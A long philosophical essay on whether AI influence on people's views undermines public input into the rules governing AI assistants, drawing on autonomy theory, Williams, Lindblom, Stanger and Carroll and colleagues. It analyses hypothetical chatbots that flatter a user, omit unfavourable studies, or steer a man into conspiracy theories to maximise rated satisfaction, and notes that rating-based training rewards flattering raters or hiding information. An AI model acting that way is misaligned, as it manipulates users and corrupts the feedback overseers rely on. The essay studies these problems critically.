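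Suppose a chatbot persuades two people with the same sound argument. One feels that any idea from a machine is contaminated, and he disowns the view when he learns its source. The other doesn't care where ideas come from. Only the second passes Christman's test, although the chatbot treated them identically. Christman could reply that this result is correct, since the test concerns each person's relation to her own views. But then the test does little to help us judge whether the chatbot did anything wrong.

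Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines **adaptive preferences**, like those of the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides that he never wanted them. Such preferences adjust to the available options through a process the person does not notice. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want something else. He holds that a person's preferences are autonomous only if, for any two sets of available options *S*₁ and *S*₂, there is no pair *x* and *y* such that she would prefer *x* to *y* when *S*₁ is available and *y* to *x* when *S*₂ is. The fox's preferences fail this condition because he would want the grapes again if he could reach them.

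Adapting can be sensible, however. A runner who injures her knee may come to prefer swimming without deciding to, and might go back to running if a surgeon cured her. It would be odd to say that her love of swimming isn't really hers. Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are rational, and he used the person's own endorsement to distinguish them from the fox's. The amendment is reasonable, but it makes this test depend on reflection, as the other two do.

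### Four participants

Four members of the assembly support letting the assistant argue with its users, and AI influenced each of them in a different way.

A chatbot persuaded Peter with the example of the two medicines. Nothing interfered with his ability to think about the question, and he has little reason to disown the view unless he objects on principle to AI as a source. He also has no independent reason to revise it, because the pharmacist confirmed the example that changed his mind.

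Ruth asked a chatbot whether people benefit when an assistant argues with them. There were ten good studies, six encouraging and four discouraging. The chatbot described the six accurately and left out the four. Ruth reasoned well from what she had, so it is hard to say that anything subverted her ability to reflect. If a developer had arranged the omission to win her over, Dworkin could call it manipulation, but if it was an accident of how the chatbot searches, his test gives no clear result, even though Ruth received the same six studies either way. She would probably object if she learned how she had formed the view. Apart from that, she would have a good reason to be less confident, at least until she had read the other four studies.

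Colin's assistant told him for months how well he took criticism, and remarked that people of his calibre want an assistant that pushes back. He supports the proposal because it suits this picture of himself. This is the clearest failure of procedural independence, because the flattery made him less willing to examine the idea. The historical test is harder to apply to him, because he might be embarrassed and drop the view, or he might insist that the assistant was right about him. Christman's condition about self-deception is meant for the second response, but applying it requires showing that Colin is deceiving himself.

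Joan never discussed the subject with a chatbot. She used to want an assistant that asks permission before it argues. For years her video feed showed only assistants that argue and assistants that agree with everything, and she gradually stopped wanting a kind that nobody seemed to offer. She can reflect on her choice between the two as clearly as anyone. But if the feed had included assistants that ask first, she would have preferred one to an assistant that argues unasked, so her preference is adaptive in Elster's sense. If she had never thought of an assistant that asks permission, she would have had no wish to give up and would be uninformed, which is closer to Ruth's position.

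| Participant | Procedural independence | Historical test | Adaptive preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter (sound reasons) | Passes | Passes, unless he rejects AI sources on principle | Passes |
| Ruth (true but selected facts) | Unclear | Probably fails | Passes |
| Colin (flattery) | Fails | Fails if he can admit that it was flattery | Passes |
| Joan (limited options) | Passes | Depends on how she feels about the feed | Fails |

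No single test clearly identifies the problem in all three doubtful cases. Ruth's case may be the most important in practice. Facts persuaded people best in the experiments, and the chatbot that Chandra and colleagues simulated could mislead with true ones. So the kind of influence that philosophers' tests handle least clearly is probably also among the most powerful.

### When AI has shaped the standards too

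The hardest objection applies to all of these tests, because each relies at some point on the person's own judgment. Suppose a researcher shows Colin the transcripts. After a year with his assistant, Colin has come to think that a good adviser recognises his client's strengths. The transcripts show an excellent adviser by that standard, so he sincerely endorses the whole process. The researcher could say that the flattery has damaged Colin's reflection and that his endorsement doesn't count. Colin can reasonably ask what makes the researcher's idea of good reflection better than his own, especially since the researcher uses an assistant too.

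Further reflection does not solve this, because Colin can only examine his standard for good advisers by using another standard, which AI may also have shaped. The regress is an old problem for theories of autonomy, since parents and schools also give children the standards by which they later judge their upbringing. With AI-assisted value-setting, though, the source of the standards may have a stake in the result. Bernard Williams expresses a similar suspicion in his critical theory principle, that acceptance of a power does not count in its favour if that power produced the acceptance.

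#### Which version of a person should judge

Asking Colin as he was before the flattery does not generally solve the problem, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They model a person whose way of evaluating an AI's actions can change, partly because of those actions, and ask which version of the person the AI should try to satisfy.

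In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob now wants it never to do so, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he became one, he would want it always to do so, even if he later recovered. An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment loses 100 points the first time it shows him the theories and gains 100 points every time after that. By the third time it is 100 points ahead, so it converts him.

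Most people would side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For instance, a man might dread opera until a friend drags him to it, and then be grateful for the rest of his life. We cannot tell from the preferences alone which version of the person is right.

Siding with the earlier version can also go badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that follows his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, though he loses 10 points of satisfaction at every step. And if the AI first meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will draw him back into conspiracy theories whenever he begins to recover. Asking Bob again later may not help, because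 he may simply repeat the preference that the AI has maintained in him. The same could happen if an influenced public were consulted a second time.

Relying on people's latest preferences is arguably worse, since it lets an AI change people in any way they approve of afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think that standard chatbot training on human ratings resembles this, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model can therefore earn a good rating by flattering the rater or hiding information. Another option is to use the preferences people would have developed without the AI. But that rules out improvements that only the AI would have brought about, and it requires defining "without the AI", which was already a problem for counterfactual independence.

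Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find a flaw in each. The most cautious is one of their own. An AI's behaviour is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that could come about would like it at least as much as having the AI do nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀), for every version θ

Here π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and EU_θ is the expected total satisfaction as judged by version θ of the person. Peter's conversation might meet this condition, because a man who cares about people's safety would want to hear about the medicines both before and after he changed his mind. For Bob, only doing nothing meets it. One fanatical version of a person can also veto an influence that every other version would welcome. Carroll and colleagues accept that the condition may often be too strict, and they doubt that any rule can settle what is best for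 someone whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without such a rule.

### What partial checks can still find

The objection shows that nobody can examine all of her standards from outside, but it doesn't rule out examining some of them. Vavova makes the same distinction about belief. Someone who doubts one belief can set it aside and use the rest to assess it, but if she sets aside all her beliefs, she has nothing left to assess them with. Ordinary errors affect only some of a person's beliefs or standards, and people find them by relying on the ones they aren't currently doubting.

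Ruth can read the four missing studies. Her standard for a good study may have come from an assistant, but it was sound enough for her to be persuaded by the other six, and it applies equally to these. Someone can describe to Joan an assistant that asks permission first, and see whether her old wish returns. Colin can read the case for the proposal without the compliments. If he finds it much weaker, the compliments probably helped persuade him, even if he still thinks that good advisers recognise their clients' strengths. People whom AI has influenced can make these checks, because each check needs only one standard that the distortion has left intact.

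Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take a similar approach. They regard AI influence on preferences as inevitable and propose several limits on it instead of a single test. One limit is that people should still endorse what happened when they look back from the end of the period. Alone, this has the weakness just described, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his conversion. But other limits do not depend on his approval. One caps how far and how fast an AI may move someone's preferences away from where they would have gone under some baseline. Another requires that the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences not become less accurate on average, which Bob's conversion would violate if the theories were false.

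These limits also have gaps. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide where people's preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction. The accuracy rule covers facts but not moral disagreement, so an assistant could follow it and still change how Colin weighs honesty against kindness. The rule might not help Ruth either, if the six studies she read left her better informed than before but less informed than she thinks.

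Vavova's principle has a deeper limit when an influence extends widely through a person's beliefs. She imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. He cannot set the distinction aside and still have anything to reason with, so he has no independent reason to think he is mistaken, and under her principle he need not revise his beliefs. This may be the right result for an individual, since it isn't irrational to fail to do the impossible, but it is uncomfortable for a public that sets rules for AI. The more of a person's standards an assistant has shaped, the fewer independent reasons they have to doubt any of them, so the principle requires the least revision from the people whom AI has influenced most.

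The evidence suggests that few people are close to that condition today. In the longest follow-up, only a small part of the effect of a deliberate attempt to persuade remained, and it concerned a single issue. People can check for such local influence using everything else they believe. Nobody has measured how years of daily AI use affect people's ideas of what counts as a good reason or a trustworthy adviser. If those ideas shifted slowly and in the same direction for everyone, a person could pass every check in this section without anyone noticing the change.

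## The argument that circularity defeats legitimacy

Critics of AI-assisted value-setting need not claim that anyone cheated. They can accept that the members of the invented assembly thought honestly about the proposal and that the clerks counted the votes correctly. Their complaint is that a developer cannot earn the right to run its assistant under some rule from the approval of people whose opinions the assistant helped to form. Set out in steps, the argument is:

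1. Public input makes rules for AI legitimate only through people's acceptance of those rules.
2. Acceptance does not count in favour of a power if that power produced the acceptance.
3. AI developers hold power of this kind, and their systems help to produce the acceptance.
4. No procedural safeguard removes influence that came before the process.

Therefore the process cannot make the rules legitimate.

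This argument is a reconstruction. The second premise comes from Bernard Williams, Enzo Rossi and Charles Lindblom, who were writing about states, social hierarchies and big business rather than AI developers. The third premise and the conclusion do not come from them.

### Where the second premise comes from

Williams, a British philosopher, held that a state must offer more than order, because a tyrant can keep order by terrorising people. If a state claims that its subjects would be wrong to resist, it owes each of them a justification that makes sense to them. But a tyrant could meet that demand by training people to find his justification convincing, so Williams added the critical theory principle. Under this principle, accepting a justification "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power" that needs justifying (quoted in Aytac 2021, *Political Realism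 and Epistemic Constraints*).

Williams describes people who learn from their instructors that the system they live under is just. They trust the instructors because the system gave them authority, and they trust the system because of what the instructors taught them. If they look for a reason to trust one without already trusting the other, they may find none. Aytac therefore reads the principle as a test of how people came to hold a belief, so even a true belief could fail it.

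*Critical Responsiveness* (Rossi, 2024) applies the same idea to opinion research. Social scientists can measure how many people consider a government legitimate, but the figure does not show whether those people have good reason to. Rossi would discount beliefs that support a hierarchy if the hierarchy produced them, because the powerful should not shape a culture in ways that make them "judges in their own affairs". He compares this to a journal editor relying on a scientist's review of her own paper, which would be reckless even though she may know its faults better than anyone. The objection is about reliability, so it applies even if she is honest.

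Lindblom, an American political scientist, described a circle in market democracies in his book *Politics and Markets* (1977). In theory, voters control business through the governments they elect. According to a 1978 review in The New York Review of Books, he thought business has three kinds of power that weaken this control. Executives decide where to put factories, which technology to use and what to invest in, with little say from consumers. Governments need the economy to do well, so they give business much of what it asks for. Companies also spend heavily on campaigns, advertising and educational material that promote free enterprise, and this spending shapes the preferences of the voters who are supposed to control business.

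This circle can form without anyone planning it. In a 2000 interview, available from Social Science Works as *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, Lindblom said that elites come to believe their own messages, and that people's preferences are "not authentic but are largely shaped by the elite". When the oil company Mobil attacked his book in a New York Times advertisement, readers could see who had paid for it. An AI assistant's influence is harder to notice because it can appear in an answer about something else.

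### A similar argument about AI

Allison Stanger (2026) comes close to this reasoning in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, though she does not cite Williams, Rossi or Lindblom. She argues that a few companies are writing the rules of public life without asking citizens, while AI becomes "the lens through which citizens read, deliberate, remember, and decide". The same company often trains the model, owns the computers it runs on and changes the terms of use on its own. She concludes that only founders from outside the industry can write rules that bind it.

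One of Stanger's main examples is the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up in 2020 to review its content decisions. Its funding eventually passed $200 million, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. Stanger concludes that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may examine and for how long.

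This example is about who controls the oversight and has little to do with where the public's opinions come from. Stanger does not suggest that citizens who use AI have lost the ability to legitimise rules, and she wants them to deliberate more. The claim that prior influence cancels their acceptance therefore goes further than her essay.

### What the public can offer besides acceptance

The first premise is too strong. A deaf man might tell an assembly that a voice assistant cannot understand his speech, and a nurse might describe patients who stopped a treatment after misreading a chatbot's answer. Their evidence can improve a rule whether or not they approve of the rule, and their use of chatbots does not make the evidence any less true. Rossi also thinks people subject to a power are usually best placed to understand its effects.

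People's consent may not settle legitimacy. Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, reads Williams as holding that consent is neither necessary nor sufficient, because some people would refuse it to any authority, however reasonable, and others give it because powerful people taught them to defer. Williams thought a justification has to satisfy a substantial part of the population, and perhaps also outside sympathisers, young people and influential critics. He left the exact list to political circumstances.

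These replies probably give developers less than they want. Customers' complaints help a manufacturer build a better kettle, but that doesn't mean the customers govern the company. OpenAI presumably hoped for more than useful feedback when it consulted the public in 2025. A better reply is that a vote confers legitimacy by giving each person an equal say, whatever formed their views, but equality among the voters does not remove the advantage of a company that has influenced all of them. It would be more accurate for the premise to be that acceptance is the main thing a public vote adds, which is enough for the argument to continue.

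### Whether circular acceptance always fails

Some theorists reject the second premise. Rossi reports the view of Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene that people's support for a power counts in its favor even if the power produced it. They follow the sociologist Max Weber, who regarded producing support as a normal part of ruling. They care whether rulers act in line with their subjects' values and whether the subjects see this. On this view, a developer whose assistant had made people fond of argumentative assistants could cite that fondness as a reason for the assembly's rule. Rossi replies that support alone does not let us tell a genuine political order from domination so successful that people have learned not to object.

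Newey worries instead that the premise would discredit too many beliefs. Schools make children learn Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, and nobody thinks this makes their acceptance of it worthless. A defender of Williams can answer that a pupil could check the law with a syringe and a pressure gauge, and that the law doesn't help justify the school's authority. The principle only needs to cover beliefs that justify the power in question.

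That answer works for physics but is less helpful for habits of obedience, which schools also teach, through their routines as much as their lessons. Newey doubts that any general test can separate the acceptable cases from the rest. Williams's test seems to depend on what people would have accepted without the power, and Newey finds no clear answer to that, for much the same reasons that "how would she have voted without AI?" often has no clear answer. He suspects that people decide such cases by their existing political loyalties.

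In what Newey calls a power loop, an authority's attempt to justify itself to the people under its power is also an exercise of that power. A developer would be in one if it designed a consultation, had its own model conduct the interviews, and then announced that the public had approved its rules. According to Newey, such an attempt raises the question it was meant to settle, so the developer needs some further reason for people to accept the result. The loop alone does not show that the justification fails.

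### Whether a chatbot's influence is coercive

Williams's principle is about coercive power, and developers do not force adults to talk to chatbots. Some people have less choice because an employer or school requires them to. Stanger also points out that users cannot take their history with one company's system to a competitor. But losing a year of saved conversations is an inconvenience, much less serious than a threat.

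Aytac's criticism of Williams makes this gap more important. He imagines a ruler who discriminates against one group, the outsiders. Everyone else, the insiders, comes to share an identity with the ruler and accepts her rule because of it. The ruler's power has produced their acceptance, so by Williams's principle it does not count. But she coerced only the outsiders. Aytac compares this to a police officer who arrests a violent man. A woman nearby feels safer and starts going out late, perhaps too carelessly. The arrest has influenced her and may have given her a false belief, but the officer coerced only the man.

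He concludes that acceptance can be a non-coercive by-product of power. He proposes the narrower principle that acceptance fails to count only if the power in question was its sole cause and someone exercised that power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept it.

Something similar to Aytac's by-product could happen with an AI assistant. A man might use one for his spreadsheets for two years. It saves him a lot of trouble, so he comes to think well of the company that makes it and, as a result, supports a rule the company favours. It would be odd to call this domination, because nobody has coerced him or even argued with him.

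#### Manipulation through unequal information

Aytac still wants the narrower principle to cover manipulation. In his example, a state censors the press and then uses its control of information to mislead people it has never threatened. He considers this indirect coercion because the people lose the ability to make an informed decision while the rulers keep it, the rulers can steer the effect deliberately, and their advantage rests on force. He takes these three features together to be sufficient, but does not say whether all are necessary.

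This leaves the hardest AI case open. Ruth could not make an informed decision because her chatbot left out the discouraging studies. If the developer had arranged the omission, the first two features would be present but not the third, since nobody had shut down libraries or other websites. If the omission were an accident, and the developer's staff relied on the same chatbot and knew no more than Ruth, there would be no imbalance either. Aytac says that when rulers share their subjects' bias, this is not domination by the state, though it may count against the society as a whole.

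Rossi avoids the difficulty by applying the principle to non-coercive power as well. A scientist's review of her own paper is worthless even if she never threatens the editor. If the problem with self-justifying power is that it makes people's beliefs unreliable, it doesn't matter whether anyone used force. Rossi's version fits chatbots better than Williams's, because the critic's worry is that people have taken advice from an adviser with a stake in the outcome.

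However, it supports a weaker conclusion. An editor who discovers that an author reviewed her own paper learns that the paper needs another reviewer, not that it is bad. Rossi accepts this and holds that a suspect history gives people some reason to withdraw their support from an institution but does not directly show anything about the institution itself. On his version, the assembly's vote might not be enough to legitimise the rule, but other arguments for the rule could still be good.

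### When AI is only part of the cause

Under Williams's test for an individual, people lose their reason to hold a moral view only if they learn that somebody's power is the "sole reason" they hold it. Few members of the assembly are in that position. Peter has the example of the two medicines, and even Colin, whose assistant flattered him for months, may have other reasons for his vote. The persuasion experiments found small lasting effects, which suggests AI is seldom anyone's only reason for a political opinion.

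But a group's decision can depend on a small influence even if no member's opinion depends on it entirely. The 61 votes that would have reversed the assembly's result were only 11% of the support for the proposal. If a company in a legal dispute privately lobbied one of three arbitrators and won by two to one, the losing side would be right to object, even if the other arbitrator in the majority had never spoken to the company. The "sole reason" standard makes sense for a person examining her own beliefs, but it is too lenient for judging a vote.

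Rossi asks instead whether the distortion is "significant", but does not set a threshold. For a vote, one sensible threshold is whether AI influence of a plausible size could have changed the result. Such influence might have been enough to change a vote of 560 to 440. Unless years of daily use turn out to have far larger effects than anyone has measured, it almost certainly could not have changed a vote of 900 to 100, because AI influence would have had to account for more than 400 of the votes in favour.

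#### What safeguards can do about earlier influence

This also weakens the fourth premise. A rule for running a meeting cannot, almost by definition, remove an influence from the previous year, but organisers may not need to remove it if they can require a majority too large for that influence to explain. A high threshold has its own bias, though, because the developer carries on as before when a proposal to restrict an assistant fails to reach it.

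People can also change their minds during the process. Stanger describes an online deliberation in Taiwan in 2024 where 447 citizens discussed how platforms should respond to deepfake investment scams. Many initially wanted to force platforms to disclose how their algorithms work, but support fell by 27.5 points after they weighed the tradeoffs. So people's initial opinions do not fix the outcome. But this result does not show that deliberation undoes AI's earlier influence in particular, and people might weigh tradeoffs by standards that AI helped to form.

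### Whether rival developers are one power

The argument applies only if the power that produced people's acceptance is the same power that their acceptance is used to justify. Suppose an assembly sets rules for one company's AI assistant, but most of its members have spent years using a rival's. If the rules harm the first company, nobody has judged their own case. The rival has influenced the judgment, which is still a problem, but a different one that calls for a different remedy.

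Lindblom faced the same question about business in general. He recognised that businesspeople disagree about many things, but thought they took the same position on certain "grand issues". He also complained in the interview that different companies' messages overlap so much that they don't offer people real alternatives.

AI developers probably divide in a similar way. For example, a rule that lets users move their saved conversations to another company would help newcomers and hurt the market leaders. But the assembly's rule affects all developers in roughly the same way, so it seems fair to treat them as one interested party in that case. They may also become more united. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the one that Wall Street funds to regulate itself. Stanger thinks this body would be much better than the current improvisation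 but would have the same weakness as Facebook's board.

Assistants could also push people in the same direction without any agreement between their developers. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so a shared lean would not be surprising. It could make the members' votes less independent of each other, but an accidental lean is not evidence that anyone was serving their own interests.

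### Which rules the argument reaches

Rossi's comparison with a journal suggests that the argument applies mainly to rules in which the developer has a stake. A scientist's favourable review of her own paper is worth little, but if she recommends rejecting it, the editor should probably listen. Similarly, people's acceptance of a rule is most suspect when the developer wants that rule.

A developer gains almost nothing from a rule that its assistant should tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. Even if a chatbot convinced every member of the assembly that this was a good rule, we would have little reason to suspect self-dealing. The rule the assembly actually passed gives the assistant permission to do more. The developer might gain from an assistant that could argue users out of their objections to AI, for example, but it might also lose customers who dislike being contradicted,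 so the size of its stake is unclear.

Suppose the members had voted to forbid assistants from arguing, after years of using assistants that argued. The developer's influence would then have worked against the ban, and one could reasonably argue that true support for it was higher than the vote suggests. This reasoning has a limit, because a rule that looks costly to a developer may help it. For example, a large company might easily afford an expensive safety test that keeps a small competitor out of the market. Organisers need information about the business to know whose interest a rule serves, and only the developer has much of that information.

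Harmless rules can also become part of the problem. Suppose the developer has a stake in only a few principles of a public constitution like the one from 2023. Each of the others might be legitimate on its own, but the developer could still use the whole list to tell people that they wrote its rules and can therefore trust it. Rossi would call this a legitimation story, a set of beliefs and other cultural material that supports an institution. The second premise applies most directly to people's acceptance of this story, because they are accepting the developer's own position and not just a rule about chest pain.

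### What would replace the process

Even if the argument succeeds, the assistant still needs rules. The developer's staff could write them, as Anthropic's did before 2023, but those employees work for the interested party and probably use its assistant as much as anyone. There are at least three other options.

#### Values recorded before chatbots

Organisers could use surveys from before chatbots became popular. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values, ran from 2017 to 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. Chatbot developers can therefore have had little influence on those answers through chatbots. But people already used search engines and social media feeds every day, and two of the companies that ran them, Google and Meta, now also make chatbots.

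The older answers also reflect other kinds of power. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting a job through personal connections was common. Fewer than half in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe was never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan see such values as rational adaptations to institutions that serve a few people at everyone else's expense, and they warn that an AI trained to follow these values would help preserve those institutions. Lindblom would probably say the same of surveys in rich countries, since he thought nobody, not even elites, escaped the messages that supported the existing order.

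Old surveys are mostly free of chatbot influence but still subject to older forms of circularity. They are also hard to use because they include questions about bribery but not about whether an assistant should argue with its users. Somebody would have to infer an answer today, possibly with an assistant's help. An 18-year-old now living under a rule based on these surveys was about 14 when the last interviews took place, so she would have had no say in it.

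#### Principles without public input

Kazeev and Phan propose a "floor" of the most basic rules, which no population's preferences could override. They think developers should train AI to be competent, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Each part has a standard that doesn't depend on public opinion. Accuracy depends on the facts, competence on results, and honesty on whether the model's statements match what it treats as probable. Lawfulness depends on whether officials apply rules predictably and to everyone.

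This escapes part of the circle, because an assistant's persuasion cannot make two medicines safe to take together. Kazeev and Phan also avoid the first premise, because they separate the quality of a rule from the legitimacy of the process behind it, and note that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. But they leave the question of authority unanswered. A family could still question a neighbour's right to set rules for their household, even if the rules were excellent.

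Kazeev and Phan also rely on interested parties to support the floor, arguing in part that people who work on AI alignment already accept it in practice and that developers already train almost all leading systems towards its goals. Kazeev and Phan also let commercial pressure affect how strictly developers enforce the floor. They would let an assistant write a sales pitch, as long as it did not invent a testimonial, because an assistant that scolded users for asking would lose them to a competitor. This may be sensible, but it means that the market helps decide how honest an assistant has to be.

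The floor would not settle the assembly's question either. It would stop an assistant from agreeing with a false belief about medicines, but whether to press an argument on someone who hasn't asked for one is largely a matter of direct versus indirect communication, which Kazeev and Phan list among the legitimate differences to which AI should adapt. Someone would still have to find out what people want. Kazeev and Phan also propose that developers publish each version of the floor and let affected communities challenge it, but those communities will have been using the assistants. Rossi would support the proposal, since he warns that experts who claim to know better than the people directly affected often have a stake in the hierarchy themselves.

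#### Founders outside the industry

Stanger wants civil society, starting with public libraries, to found and govern AI systems. She once thought universities could do it, but they increasingly depend on AI companies for computing power and research credits, which she calls a "conflict of position". She estimates that a first federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, which philanthropy could pay. The full system would need $50 billion to $75 billion of federal money over five years.

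Her alternative deals with the interested party better than the other two, because the developer has no control over the process if a library board runs all of it. But her founders would have authority only over the systems they run. They would need a law or the developer's agreement to bind a commercial assistant, and the developer could later withdraw its agreement, as Facebook's treatment of its board suggests.

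Independent founders would not remove AI's prior influence. Library board members use chatbots, as do the residents they would consult, and Stanger relies on such consultations. Her examples are Taiwan and Warren County, Kentucky, where nearly 8,000 residents helped to propose and vote on ideas for the area's next 25 years. A different organiser runs the consultation, but the opinions still come from the same public. Lindblom doubted even founders, and thought a convention to write a new American constitution would be a catastrophe because of the values the participants would put into it.

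Stanger's plan includes a regular chance to stop using the AI. She describes a county historical society with a small AI system that answers questions about local records and cites the box and folder that hold each source. The system's charter lasts three years, and the system shuts down unless the society's board votes to renew it. By then, the board may have been using the system for three years.

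## The argument that circularity is unavoidable and should be managed

People who vote on how to fund the schools they once attended are in much the same position as the historical society's board. A defender of AI-assisted value-setting can argue that this is normal:

1. Schools, parties, churches and the media have always formed the views that democracies then count.
2. We do not call every such vote illegitimate.
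3. AI influence does not differ from these older influences in a way that changes the verdict.

Therefore legitimacy has to depend on how people can check the influence, because no process without influence is available.

This is a parity argument, meaning it holds that cases alike in relevant ways should be treated alike. Like the argument that circularity defeats legitimacy, it is a reconstruction. Much of the support for its first two premises comes from political theorists writing about elected representatives rather than chatbots.

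### Representatives who help to create their constituency

In *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, the political theorist Lisa Disch (2012) argues that representatives help to create the interests they claim merely to stand for, which she calls the constituency paradox. On the usual picture of representation, citizens already have these interests and elect someone to act on them. In a conference paper with the same title, Disch cites research on how citizens learn about politics, which found that groups define their interests in response to proposals that representatives make "from the top down".

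In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, Fossen gives the example of a party for the elderly. Suppose that a country's older people include landlords and tenants, and that few of them think of themselves as a group. The party campaigns on pensions, and many older people begin to vote as pensioners. The party now represents a group that exists partly because of its campaign. But if nobody had voted for the party, Fossen notes, that would have suggested that old people did not see themselves as the party portrayed them.

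This causes trouble for anyone who judges a government by whether it does what voters want. Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, describes researchers who expect governments to respond to people's preferences and then find that those preferences depend on context. Disch attributes the problem to the researchers' expectation that preferences exist before governments respond to them, rather than to voters' incompetence.

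Her own standard for legitimate representation is reflexivity, which is whether a system lets people contest and revise the views it helps to form. She applies this standard to the system as a whole, so a one-sided party does not make an election illegitimate as long as its rivals can answer it where voters will hear them.

Under this standard, AI's influence on some of the 560 members who voted for the assembly's proposal matters less than whether opponents could put their case to the members and whether the 440 who lost can bring the question back. If a petition could reopen the question next year, the vote would be more legitimate than an identical one that bound everyone for a decade.

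### Asking people what they want also influences them

Even when nobody tries to persuade participants, the process of collecting their views affects those views. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic experiment in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read about its survival rate than when they read about its death rate, although the odds were identical. They also cite evidence that people's preferences depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If the organisers in 2023 had asked participants to rank statements instead of voting on them one at a time, they might have ended up with a different constitution, even without any influence from AI.

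Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, conclude that there is no collective will apart from the procedures people use to find one. Each procedure includes an assumption about what makes a result representative. Pollsters assume that a small random sample mirrors the population. Polis counts a statement as representative if people who otherwise disagree support it. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens studies and discusses a question before voting, so the result shows what the public would think under better conditions.

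Even a public with no AI could give different answers to a poll, a Polis vote and a deliberative poll. This weakens a common form of the complaint about prior influence, which depends on there being one answer to what the public would have said without AI.

Revel and Pénigaud still hold that some results are better than others. They want "reasonable representations" of the public, which respond to real changes in what people want but can still be wrong. They say a result should serve as a compass, which helps people choose a direction, rather than as a geodetic marker, a fixed point from which surveyors measure. They warn against using AI-assisted summaries to make binding decisions or to justify political decisions after the fact.

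A developer that accepted this could not announce that the public had settled a rule. But the advice is also convenient for developers, because a consultation that binds no one is easy to ignore. (Revel works at Meta, which makes an AI assistant.) If the result is only a compass, someone else decides where to go, and in AI-assisted value-setting that is usually the developer.

### Constitutions that began with exclusions

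Landemore offers a historical reason for accepting an imperfect start. She concedes that rules based on what chatbot users say would have limited legitimacy, because the users may not represent humanity. But men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and later generations kept those constitutions and corrected the exclusion over time.

She uses the comparison to defend an unrepresentative sample, and it works less well for a sample that AI has already influenced. Women who could not vote knew it, so they were able to organise for change. People whose views an assistant has changed may not know that there is anything to correct. The corrections were also slow. Delegates drafted the United States Constitution in 1787, and the amendment barring states from denying women the vote came in 1920.

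Still, the history of women's suffrage is evidence that people can question what their institutions taught them. The women who demanded the vote, and the men who eventually agreed, had grown up with schools, churches and newspapers that often taught that women should not have it. Such a movement would be hard to explain if a society's influence on its members were as complete as critics of circularity sometimes suggest.

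### Which influenced votes we accept

The second premise describes what people do, and people might be wrong to do it. Lindblom thought ordinary democratic control was circular too. But anyone who rejected every circular vote would also have to reject votes to regulate business, and few critics of AI companies would want that.

People do reject some votes because of how the voters formed their views. If a ruling party owned every newspaper and broadcaster and banned its opponents from speaking, most of us would not accept a referendum it won, even if the count was honest. Influence was milder in 1920s Montana, where the Anaconda Copper Mining Company controlled many of the daily newspapers but its opponents could still campaign. In 1924 voters approved a new tax on large mines, though they also removed the governor who had fought for it. It would be strange to call that vote illegitimate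 because of who controlled the newspapers.

So we accept influence only when opponents have a fair chance to answer it. This is narrower than the second premise and close to Disch's standard. The third premise therefore depends largely on whether AI influence is harder to answer than the older kinds.

### Whether AI influence is different

#### Few sources

ChatGPT has about a billion monthly users, and Landemore reports about a billion for Meta AI and more than 900 million for Google's Gemini. She points out that no government or broadcaster has ever been in two-way contact with so many people at once. The assistants' answers may also reflect similar views. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular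 or more individualist than any society on Earth.

Within a single country, older media were sometimes more concentrated than this. The BBC was the only television broadcaster in Britain until 1955. The difference is therefore one of degree, mostly in geographical reach. Churches and newspapers were influential in Britain too, but the BBC still had to operate under a public charter, and Parliament eventually allowed a competitor. If assistants are like broadcasters, that is a reason to put similar duties on them.

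#### Personal tailoring

Priests and canvassers have always adapted what they say to the listener. In the persuasion experiments, tailoring also added little to AI's effect.

The larger change is that one source can now adapt its message privately for millions of people. Every reader of a newspaper editorial sees the same words, so an opponent can answer them the next day. Canvassers speak in private, but a party needs thousands of them, and they will not all say the same thing or keep quiet about it afterwards. An assistant can give each of a million users a different version of an argument, and an opponent might not see any of them. This adds only a little persuasive power, but it makes the argument so much harder to answer that it comes close to a difference of kind.

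#### Speed

Speed was probably AI's main advantage over the debaters, but it is also a difference of degree, since a president's radio address could reach most of a country in one evening.

The effect of reflexivity depends on how quickly influence spreads compared with how quickly people can correct it. A developer that updates its assistant every three months will release eight versions between assemblies held two years apart. An unintended bias in the first version could shape opinion for most of those two years before anyone could vote on it.

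#### Opacity

Newspaper headlines were public and libraries kept copies, so a historian can still work out how a newspaper covered a strike a century ago, even though readers could not attend the meetings where editors chose the headlines. By contrast, conversations with an assistant are private, and the developer holds the records.

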